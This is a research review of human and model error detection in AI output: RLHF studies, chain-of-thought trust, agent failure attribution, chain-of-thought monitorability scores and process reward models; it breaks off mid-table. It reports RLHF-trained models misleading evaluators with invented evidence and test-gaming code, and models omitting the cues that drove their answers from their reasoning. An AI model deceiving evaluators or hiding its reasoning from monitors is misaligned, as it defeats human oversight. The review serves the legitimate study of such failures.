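Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. This rewards answers that look right, which may make the remaining errors harder for people to see.

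*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people find errors in two tasks. In the reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

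The table shows how often evaluators rejected wrong answers and programs. It includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The researchers ran the reading experiment twice, with training signals based on different human ratings.

| Task | Detection rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, ratings of general chatbot answers | 53% | 30% |
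| Programming | 70% | 52% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their work more often. In the reading task, the trained models contradicted themselves less and invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One passed only 27% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58%.

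Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard after the training. When the researchers instead trained models to be correct, wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the imperfect training signal seems to have been the main cause. In the experiment with Tulu 3.1 8B, LLM judges also rejected fewer wrong answers after a stage of training on preferences.

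The time limits probably increased the effect in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people cannot read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Someone with an hour could check the quotations and read the surrounding text. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and current models differ in both ability and training.

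### Whether seeing the reasoning helps

All these readers saw an argument, critique or program. To learn whether seeing the reasoning helps people find wrong answers, researchers also need a group that sees only the answer.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included such a group. Their study had five groups of 25 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants earned a bonus for correct judgements.

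| What readers saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| The full chain of thought | 46% | 25% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 49% | 34% |
| An argument for the answer | 42% | 26% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues' figures poorly support their conclusion that chains of thought are persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments on both sides help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who saw the full chain of thought rejected wrong answers as often as readers who saw only the answer, but rejected far fewer right ones. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 with the chain of thought, 0.5 with arguments on both sides, and 0.2 with the answer alone. Each rejection rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the small differences between types of explanation could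 easily be due to chance.

The effect also depended on how well readers knew the material. Among those who said they could not solve the problem, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone and 59% with the chain of thought. Among the few who said they already knew the answer, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 64% with the chain of thought. The second comparison is especially uncertain, but readers who can solve a problem need the model's reasoning less, and it may lead them to abandon a correct judgement.

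Readers who called a chain of thought helpful accepted 87% of the answers and were right 56% of the time. Those who called it unhelpful accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. A reader's feeling of having understood the reasoning is therefore a poor sign that it is sound. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), readers found DeepSeek-R1's raw chains harder to follow than summaries, but such clarity ratings do not show which format would expose more errors.

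Two other experiments suggest that wrong AI answers can mislead people. In a small first study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants' final answers matched ChatGPT's in 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT had first answered wrongly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring and found that adding written reasoning to a wrong AI suggestion made people more likely to get the answer wrong.

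People find errors better when they can check each step themselves. *ReTrace* (2025) used easy questions with clear answers, and readers of raw chains of thought judged 17 of 18 correctly.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave each of 125 undergraduates ten solutions to school mathematics problems, nine with a planted error and one without. The students had no time limit and took about a minute per solution.

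With plain text, 73.5% of the students' verdicts were correct and their localisation accuracy was 66.1%. Nine in ten solutions were flawed, so calling every solution wrong would have given 90% accuracy. The students detected between 71% and 82% of the flawed solutions, depending on how they judged the one sound solution. They may have expected about half the solutions to be sound and become reluctant to reject one after another.

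Other students saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the calculations that used it. Their verdict accuracy was higher, at 85.6%, as was their localisation, at 85.2%. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, localisation and response time, which is probably a mistake, but separate comparisons also favour the diagram. If the result holds, the layout of the reasoning can affect how many errors people find, even when the errors and the subject stay the same.

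### Experienced readers

Expertise seems to help, but not always. *AI Knows Best?* compared tutors with crowd workers. When the AI was wrong and gave its reasoning with highlighted text, tutors were wrong 72% of the time and crowd workers 84%. With reasoning alone, the figures were 75% and 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. Tutors were misled less often overall, but most still followed wrong suggestions in a subject they knew.

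Experts can miss errors too. The clinician in *FindTheFlaws* detected fewer than half of the errors in solutions to hard medical questions. Olympiad graders also disagree on marks.

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compares graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants in a university course that required proofs. One assistant from each group and a grading system based on o3-mini marked the same 30 submissions, each with five parts. The two assistants gave the same mark for the quality of the solution in 87% of cases. The grading system's mark matched the graduate assistants' in 67% of cases and the undergraduates' in 63%.

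Disagreements between the assistants often arose because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with them, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. It also took marks off for skipped steps that the course allowed. As in the moral judgements, whether a missing step is an error depends partly on what readers may take for granted.

The study does not give detection rates because it had no separate list of the errors in each proof. Assistants could agree often and still miss the same errors. On the final part, the assistants agreed in 93% of cases and the model agreed with each group in only 33%, but these figures alone cannot show who was right. The proofs also came from students, whose mistakes may differ from a model's.

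Even experienced readers may become less careful over a long session. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency. The tasks and scoring methods changed between rounds, so fatigue is only one possible explanation.

### Comparing subjects

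The detection rates in these experiments range from 27% to about 80%. The table shows results for readers without model-written critiques, and the results from Wen and colleagues are for the models before RLHF.

| Study | Material | Readers | Time | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | School mathematics, planted errors | Undergraduates | No limit; about 1 minute each | 71–82% |
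| Wen and colleagues | Programs, natural errors | Students with Python experience | Up to 10 minutes | 70% |
| Wen and colleagues | Reading, natural errors | Experienced readers | Up to 3 minutes | 53–59% |
| Park and colleagues | Moral judgements, planted errors | Crowd workers | About 7 minutes for the whole task | 39–69% |
| Palod and colleagues | Exam mathematics and science, natural errors | High-school graduates | About 20 minutes planned for eight | 46% |
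| Saunders and colleagues | Summaries, deliberately hidden flaws | Paid annotators | No limit | 27% |

No two rows have the same task, time and expertise. Even the two experiments by Wen and colleagues differ in all three. The programmers could also run the code, while the readers had no comparable test. The low figure for summaries does not mean that summaries are harder to check than programs, because the summary writers were trying to hide the flaws.

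Detection rates differ about as much within a single subject as between subjects. Readers of moral judgements detected contradictions more often than omissions, by 30 percentage points. Training models on human approval lowered detection by 18 to 24 points. In both comparisons, the task, the kind of reader and the time allowed stayed the same.

Palod and colleagues tested the same kind of reader under the same conditions on mathematics, physics and chemistry questions, but their main results combine the three subjects. The closest match between subjects is in *FindTheFlaws*, where experts did about equally well in law, surgery and Lojban, although the number of experts differed between subjects.

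## Errors in the records of AI agents and the monitoring of visible reasoning

The people in these experiments judged finished text. An AI agent also acts, for example by searching the web, running programs or sending messages, so anyone who wants to know why it failed has to read a record of what it did. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step of such a record: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took, and what came back, such as a search result or an error message. Records of software tasks often exceed 40 steps, and some records of long tasks exceed 100,000 tokens.

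### The decisive step

In a written solution, a mistake usually affects the later steps. But an agent gets feedback as it works, so it may notice a mistake and repair it. An agent's record can therefore contain errors that did no harm.

Other errors spread to later steps, where their effects can look worse than the original mistake. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe a run in which a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent's later attempts to recover also went wrong. A checker that scores each step separately will tend to identify one of those attempts, instead of the click, as the source of the failure.

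Researchers try to identify the decisive step in a failed run, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines it through a thought experiment in which everything before a step stays fixed, a correct version replaces the step, and the later steps adapt. The test is whether the final output would then be right. If no single correction would be enough, the answer is the smallest set of steps whose correction would be.

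In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common.

- At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it.
- At step 16, another agent left *Demon Slayer* out of the top ten, put *Wonder Woman 1984* in, and found five shared films.
- At step 19, the system answered five. The right answer was six.

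Step 16 is decisive because it is the earliest step whose correction would fix the answer. Correcting step 19 would also fix it, but step 19 came later, and step 12 had nothing to correct. If an agent had also misread the table at step 14 and reread it correctly at step 15, step 14 would be the first error. A checker following the ProcessBench rule would have to name step 14, although step 16 would still be decisive.

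An annotator who only reads the record has to estimate what would have happened after a correction. Rerunning the agent only partly answers the question, because agents behave differently from run to run. Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, also cannot be undone. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why process reward models are hard to build for agents, and notes that models trained for one task often fail on others.

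### Results on Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues released Who&When, a test set of 184 failed runs, in 2025. Software had assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, and people had designed the system by hand in the other 58. Annotators marked the decisive step in each run and the agent responsible for it. The automatic runs average about 9 steps and the hand-built ones about 29, so guessing at random would find the right step roughly 11% and 3% of the time, respectively.

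The table shows how often models named the exact step. "Direct" means the researchers simply asked the model, and CHIEF is an earlier method that traces causes backwards through the record.

| Method | Model | Automatic systems | Hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.0% | 10.3% |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.0% | 29.1% |
| CHIEF | MiniMax 2.5 | 37.3% | 17.0% |
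| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0% | 25.9% |
| Direct | Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Direct | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Direct | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Direct | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

Rafi and colleagues propose FALAT, a method in which a model first describes how the task should go, without seeing the agent's steps. The model then summarises the record in short windows and picks out suspicious steps. It labels the links between these steps by whether the later one builds on the earlier one, corrects it, ignores it or introduces a new error. For each of the three strongest candidates, the model judges whether correcting that step would have produced the right answer. Finally, it compares its choice with the steps on either side.

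Rafi and colleagues compare their best scores, 46.0% and 29.1%, with the 38.8% and 18.9% that an earlier paper reported for Claude Sonnet 4. Their best scores came from two other models, so this comparison does not show how much the search helps. The comparison with CHIEF is fairer because both methods used the same models. With GPT-5.4 Mini, FALAT was right in 42.0% of automatic runs and 22.2% of hand-built ones, compared with 27.0% and 13.8% for CHIEF.

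FALAT's accuracy depended more on its summaries than on its labelled links. GPT-5.4 Mini's score on automatic runs fell by 10.3 points without the summaries and by 4.7 points, or about six runs, without the links. Long records may be hard to check partly because there is so much to read, whatever the structure of the errors.

The last four rows of the table come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), written by a different team from the one that made ProcessBench. Newer models asked directly did about as well as older models with a search, or better. But the percentages are consistent with a test on only 63 automatic and 28 hand-built runs, so the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on hand-built systems is a single run, or 3.6 points.

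All these models were much better at identifying the agent at fault than the step. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the hand-built runs. An agent may act many times in a record, so identifying it narrows the search but does not locate the error.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether small models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the decisive step from a model's internal activations. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe was right in 44% of automatic runs, compared with 21% for the best prompt. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model contains the answer but doesn't output it. But the probe was trained on labelled runs from the same collection, so it may also have learned patterns in that collection, such as where decisive errors tend to occur.

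### Near misses and planted errors

Deng and colleagues tested their own method, DeFA, on all 184 runs. DeFA maps which steps used the results of other steps, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. They also tested it on 300 text records from Who&When Pro, a later collection with planted errors. The table shows results for one model, GLM-5.2.

| Runs | Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
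|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Whole record at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro | Whole record at once | 69.7% | 80.0% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA | 80.3% | 89.3% | 95.3% |

On Who&When, DeFA beats the simple prompt by 35 points when the model must identify the exact step, but by only 10 points when an adjacent step also counts as correct. With the simple prompt, the model chose a step right next to the decisive one in 29% of the runs. It may have picked the result of an action instead of the action itself, or miscounted the steps. This error would matter little to someone who will read that part of the record anyway, so exact-step accuracy understates how useful the simple prompt would be in practice.

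The three-step column is less informative. In a nine-step record, a window of three steps on each side can cover seven of the nine.

With the simple prompt, GLM-5.2 located planted errors in Who&When Pro far more often than natural ones in Who&When. The two other models that Deng and colleagues tested showed gaps of similar size. Natural errors could be harder to locate because they are subtler, but the labels also differ. Whoever plants an error knows where it is, whereas an annotator of a natural failure has to judge which step was decisive. Who&When Pro also accepts more than one answer for some runs. The gap shrinks from 52 points when only the exact step counts as correct to 33 when answers within one step also count, so part of it probably reflects how precisely the answers match the labels.

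### Results on other collections

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared methods for locating errors on Who&When and two other collections, CORRECT-Error and TraceElephant. The runs in TraceElephant come from Captain-Agent, which assembles teams of agents automatically, and Magentic-One, which uses a team designed by people. In "binary search", a model repeatedly decides which half of the record contains the error. The figures show exact-step accuracy.

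| Method and model | Who&When, automatic | Who&When, hand-built | CORRECT-Error | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record, GPT-4o | 15% | 7% | 28% | 16% | 6% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 21% | 14% | 44% | 14% | 13% |
| Binary search, GPT-4o | 22% | 5% | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| Binary search, Qwen3.5-9B | 3% | 14% | 60% | 1% | 5% |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | 62% | 36% | 23% |

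SOAP, the researchers' own method, gives each step an error score based on a model's internal activations. It then adds a weighted average of the later steps' scores, with more weight on steps that draw heavily on the one being scored. This shifts the scores towards the step where an error began and away from the later steps where it becomes visible. SOAP is trained on failed runs without step labels, but the researchers used labels on a fifth of each collection to choose its settings.

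The ranking of simpler methods can reverse from one collection to another. With GPT-4o, binary search did slightly better than step-by-step checking on the automatic Who&When runs but 35 points worse on CORRECT-Error. With Qwen3.5-9B, binary search was right 60% of the time on CORRECT-Error and almost never on two of the other collections. One possible explanation is that Qwen tends to choose the same half regardless of what the record contains, which works well if most decisive errors are in that half.

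These collections mix question answering, coding and tool use. Each score combines all the tasks in a set, so the scores do not show whether errors are easier to find in coding than in web browsing.

### Only failed runs

All of these collections consist of failed runs. The checker has to locate the error but not decide whether there is one, so the tests don't measure its false-alarm rate. In everyday use, a checker would also be given successful runs, many with harmless or repaired mistakes, and would have to avoid flagging them.

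Knowing that a run failed may itself raise models' scores. When Zeng and colleagues told Llama 3 70B that every solution in MR-Ben was wrong, it located more than twice as many first errors. If knowing about the failure has a similar effect with agent records, a model that finds the decisive step in half of known failures would find it less often when failed and successful runs are mixed. Adding successful runs to these collections would be an easy way to test this, because identifying a successful run requires no step labels.

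### What monitorability scores measure

Many developers also use monitors to read a model's reasoning as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. This definition includes catching mistakes, but the scores researchers publish are usually narrower.

Anwar and colleagues define the benefit of reading a model's reasoning for a monitor that predicts some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The benefit is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus that of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. If 30% of programs cheat and the prompts give no clue which, the prompt-only monitor can reach at most 70% accuracy, by always predicting that the program does not cheat. If reading the reasoning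 raises accuracy to 95%, the benefit is 25 percentage points. Reasoning can affect the output and still bring no benefit, if it affects only parts unrelated to the property.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, use a score that measures whether the reasoning reveals what drove an answer. They give a model a question with and without a cue, which in some tasks is the correct answer presented as the user's guess. If a₁ is the model's accuracy with the cue and a₀ its accuracy without it, then at least a share

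R = (a₁ − a₀) / a₁

of the correct answers with the cue must be due to the cue. A monitor then reads each correct response and flags it if the reasoning says that it relied on the cue. The score is

min(share of correct responses flagged / R, 1).

Suppose a model is right in one run out of four without the cue and in all four with it, so R = 0.75. If the monitor flags three of the four responses, the score is 1. If it flags two, the score is 0.5/0.75, or 0.67.

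This is very different from finding mistakes. The score includes only responses with correct answers. A sound derivation that never mentions the cue counts against the model, as it would for the small Llama model that did not disclose its use of a hint. A response full of bad arithmetic counts in the model's favour if it states that the model followed the user's guess. False alarms carry no penalty, so a monitor that flagged every response would score 100%.

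*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, uses a score that does account for false alarms. The score is the detection rate multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate, so a monitor that detects 80% of cases with 10% false alarms scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. The paper found that monitors did better when given the model's reasoning than when given only its actions, and that longer chains of thought were typically more monitorable. But here too, the items counted as flawed are those with some property of interest, which need not be an error.

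### Scores by task

Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times and so can do more computation for each word they write. The table shows scores for two small looped models and one ordinary model under standard conditions. The monitor had access only to the reasoning. A "condition" cue is an extra fact or requirement that the model should take into account.

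| Task | Cue | Ouro-2.6B (looped) | Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | GLM-4.7-Flash (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law judgements | Condition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preferences | Condition | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Knowledge | Condition | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Logic | Answer | 73% | 77% | 94% |
| Science | Answer | 66% | 58% | 31% |
| Engineering | Answer | 56% | 65% | 45% |
| Health | Answer | 55% | 80% | 92% |
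| Safety | Answer | 28% | 73% | 56% |

Ouro-2.6B's scores were still nearly 100% on law, 57% on health and 32% on safety when the monitor could also read the final response.

The law task uses a condition cue and the health task uses an answer cue, so the difference in their scores does not establish that legal reasoning is more transparent than medical reasoning. A model that has to apply a condition will normally mention it, and all three condition tasks score close to 100%. A model that has seen the answer can work towards it without saying so. The order of the five tasks with answer cues depends on the model, with health second lowest for Ouro-2.6B and second highest for GLM-4.7-Flash.

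Chance may also lower the scores on some tasks. Wang and colleagues average only over questions that the model answered correctly more often with the cue than without it, and they describe running each version of a question four times. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly, with or without the cue, would meet that condition by chance about 36% of the time. Because the cue made no difference, the model's reasoning need not mention it, but the omission would count as a failure to reveal the cue.

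The cue raised Ouro-2.6B's accuracy from 3% to 63% on the health questions and from 54% to 68% on the safety questions. Nearly all of its correct health answers must therefore have depended on the cue, so the health score of 55% is good evidence that the reasoning often left the cue out. The safety score of 28% is harder to interpret because the model answered more than half of those questions correctly without the cue.

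Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are less monitorable in general. The looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81% across the eight tasks, compared with 66% to 77% for six ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the looped design.

### How development changes what the reasoning shows

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines which parts of a model's development affect monitorability. It measures two proxies for monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how much it can control what its written reasoning contains. An increase in either could make monitoring harder.

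The two measures respond to different parts of model development. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are already weakening, based on the UK AI Security Institute's own tests.

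A model's ability to work without written reasoning is probably the bigger problem for someone looking for mistakes. If a model does a calculation without writing it down, a checker cannot find the wrong line and has to redo the work or test the answer. The written reasoning would then contain more gaps, and in Park and colleagues' moral-judgement experiment, both people and models detected omissions less often than any other kind of error.

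## Whether a detector trained on one subject works on another

Most of the checkers described so far are general-purpose models that researchers prompted to look for mistakes. Developers can also train models specifically for this task, such as process reward models. These models are usually trained on mathematics, so their usefulness in law or medicine depends on how well their skill transfers.

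### Training a process reward model

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers put a marker after each step of a solution and add a small output layer that estimates the probability that the step is correct at each marker. They then train the model on solutions in which the first error is labelled. In the triangle solution that gives √169 as 16, steps 1 to 3 are labelled correct and step 4 wrong. Step 5 gets no label because it depends on the mistake.

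Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write out the quantity that training increases. If rₜ is the model's probability that step t is correct, its probability that the first error is at step j is

r₁ × r₂ × … × rⱼ₋₁ × (1 − rⱼ).

If a model gives the first four steps of the triangle solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step 4 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45. Training raises this probability across many thousands of solutions.

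People can supply the labels. For PRM800K, the best-known collection, annotators marked steps in mathematical solutions as good, neutral or bad. Labelling by hand is slow and imperfect. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports that annotators qualified if they agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time.

The Math-Shepherd collection uses another method, repeated completion. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This needs no annotators, but it measures whether a step is useful rather than whether it is correct, since a model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. On a question with four options, about a quarter of completions would be right by luck even after a hopeless step.

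A stronger model can also label the steps. For *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong step in solutions to 10,828 questions from PRM800K. The quality of such labels depends heavily on the information the labelling model is given. In *VersaPRM* (2025), Zeng, Zhang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the correct answers and definitions of good and bad steps, then had it label solutions in 14 subjects. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the model's "no error" labels and 70% of its "error" labels. Without the answers and definitions, the figures were 7% and 62%.

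Mathematics suits all three methods because it has clear steps and many problems with known answers. Gadetsky and colleagues train without labels, using a language model's own probabilities, but they still use the mathematics solutions in PRM800K.

A detector trained on mathematics may learn skills that apply to any subject, such as noticing that a step contradicts an earlier one. It may also learn the rules of algebra, common mathematical mistakes, or what a bad step in mathematics typically looks like. How readily it flags errors will be suited to mathematics and may be wrong for subjects where errors are rarer or steps are less explicit.

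### Three standards for transfer

Papers often say that a detector "generalises", but this can mean at least three things:

- It does better in the new subject than the same model did before training.
- It does better than a general-purpose model that researchers simply prompt.
- It does as well as a detector trained in the new subject.

A detector can meet the first standard and still be useless if the untrained model was very poor. The second standard matters most to someone choosing a checker, but it gets harder to meet whenever a better general model comes out. The third shows whether labels from the new subject are still worth collecting. It is not always hard to meet, since the small models trained to review scientific papers missed nearly all the planted errors.

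### Training on four tasks and testing on a fifth

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran an early transfer test on five artificial tasks, including Dyck languages, which involves closing brackets in the right order. They used chains of thought written by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn. They trained a much smaller PaLM 2 model on four tasks and tested it on the fifth, holding out each task in turn. The detector had to identify the first wrong step or indicate that there was no mistake.

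The table shows the percentage of correct responses. Tyen and colleagues compare the classifier with the first PaLM 2 column, where Unicorn read the whole chain at once. The "best prompt" columns come from their separate test of three prompting methods. The last column is calculated from the number of chains without a mistake.

| Task left out of training | Trained classifier | PaLM 2, whole chain | PaLM 2, best prompt | GPT-4, best prompt | Always answering "no mistake" |
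|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22 | 12 | 16 | 44 | 11 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 38 | 18 | 56 | 91 | 13 |
| Logical deduction | 6 | 7 | 38 | 68 | 2 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26 | 22 | 24 | 44 | 21 |
| Dyck languages | 34 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 34 |

The classifier beat the whole-chain prompt on four tasks, but only two of these results are good evidence of transfer. On arithmetic, it did only slightly better than always answering "no mistake". On logical deduction, choosing a step at random would have been right about 12% of the time, twice as often as the classifier.

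The largest gain, in Dyck languages, may not be real. The classifier's score of 33.57% matches 331 correct responses on the full set of 986 chains, while PaLM 2's score matches 65 correct responses on a sample of 592. A third of the chains in the full set have no mistake, compared with 8% in the sample. The classifier therefore seems to have been tested on an easier set, and it did no better there than always answering "no mistake".

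GPT-4 was better on every task. These tasks need almost no specialist knowledge, and a single model generated all the chains, so the test covers only a narrow kind of transfer.

### From mathematics to 13 other subjects

Zeng and colleagues tested detectors on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to 150 questions per subject. They measured how well the detectors helped to choose an answer, not how many errors the detectors found. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question 16 times, and each answer counted as a vote weighted by the lowest score the detector gave any step in its chain of thought. If nine answers were A, with a lowest score of 0.2 each, and seven were B, with 0.6 each, a plain vote would pick A, but the weighted vote would pick B by 4.2 to 1.8.

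The most useful comparison is between LlamaPRM800K, trained only on mathematics, and VersaPRM, the same model after further training on all 14 subjects. The table shows how many percentage points each detector added to the accuracy of a plain vote.

| Subject | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (mathematics only) | LlamaPRM800K (mathematics only) | VersaPRM (14 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.8 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
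| Physics | 2.9 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| Chemistry | 2.0 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| Biology | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Health | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Law | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| History | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The mathematical detectors helped in physics and chemistry, where many questions involve calculation, but hardly at all in most other subjects. VersaPRM did better than both in every subject, including the six not shown. Its advantage over LlamaPRM800K was 7 points in law but less than 1 in history, where one question is worth about 0.7 points.

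VersaPRM was also trained on more data and more questions in the test's format. To control for this, Zeng and colleagues trained two more versions, one on only the mathematics questions in their new data and the other on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The mixed version did better on other subjects and slightly better on mathematics, so the amount of data and the format cannot fully explain the results.

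This is good evidence that detectors trained only on mathematics do worse than those whose training includes the target subject. But VersaPRM was tested on the same 14 subjects it was trained on, so its results do not show how well a broadly trained detector would work on a subject outside its training data.

### Adding planning problems

Pisano and Navigli generated training data from planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving parcels between cities. Planning software can check whether an action is impossible, leads to a dead end, wastes moves or belongs to the shortest plan, so it can label every step without help from people or language models.

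Detectors trained on PRM800K plus planning data had higher F1 than those trained on PRM800K alone in all six MR-Ben subjects tested. The table shows the two components of F1 for the detector based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Subject | First errors located | False alarms | ProcessBench-style F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27% → 40% | 31% → 50% | 39 → 44 |
| Biology | 15% → 25% | 13% → 29% | 25 → 37 |
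| Physics | 20% → 34% | 35% → 44% | 31 → 42 |
| Medicine | 14% → 25% | 16% → 38% | 24 → 36 |
| Chemistry | 17% → 26% | 26% → 41% | 27 → 36 |
| Logic | 13% → 19% | 31% → 49% | 22 → 28 |

The detector located more errors in every subject but also raised more false alarms, as a stricter detector would. This change tends to raise F1 because the share of errors located is the lower of the two accuracies. Their ordinary average fell in every subject except physics.

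The results for a detector based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B are more encouraging. Its ordinary average rose in four of the six subjects, and in biology it located more errors while raising slightly fewer false alarms. Some of the benefit therefore seems real. But it may not come from the planning data specifically, because adding that data roughly doubled the training set, and Pisano and Navigli did not test adding the same amount of mathematics data.

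A Qwen detector trained only on planning problems did poorly on MR-Ben, with an average F1 of 15, compared with 31 for one trained only on PRM800K. But the planning detector scored 84 on a type of planning problem left out of its training, compared with 91 on the types it was trained on. It transferred much better between tasks with the same structure and similar wording.

### From logic puzzles to mathematics

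Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested whether training on logic transfers to mathematics. They generated correct chains of logical deductions, planted an error in each and recalculated the later steps so that they followed from it. A symbolic prover, a program that applies the rules of logic, checked that the planted step did not follow from the earlier ones. A language model then rewrote the chains in ordinary prose.

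The table shows F1 on ProcessBench for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column comes from Pisano and Navigli, who trained the same model on PRM800K.

| Problems | Untrained | 5,000 puzzles | 20,000 puzzles | Trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | 3.8 | 18.0 | 21.2 | 61.1 |
| High-school competitions | 3.0 | 10.3 | 21.3 | 51.3 |
| Olympiads (OlympiadBench) | 5.3 | 4.1 | 18.6 | 36.5 |
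| Olympiads (Omni-MATH) | 4.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 | 38.6 |
| Average | 4.1 | 10.0 | 19.2 | 46.9 |

Training on puzzles clearly improved the model, but from a starting F1 near 4. A score that low can mean that a detector gives nearly every solution the same verdict, so part of the gain may come from learning to use both verdicts. The puzzle-trained detector scored about a third as high as the mathematics-trained one on grade-school problems and about half as high on OlympiadBench. These fractions are rough because the two teams used different training methods.

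### From mathematics to agents and general questions

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained detectors with 4 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics only. Unlike most process reward models, GPRM judges each step using the steps after it as well as those before it, and its input includes its own earlier verdicts. It writes a short analysis before each judgment. The researchers tested it on failed agent runs, where it had to identify the earliest critical error.

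| Checker | Household tasks | Online shopping | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
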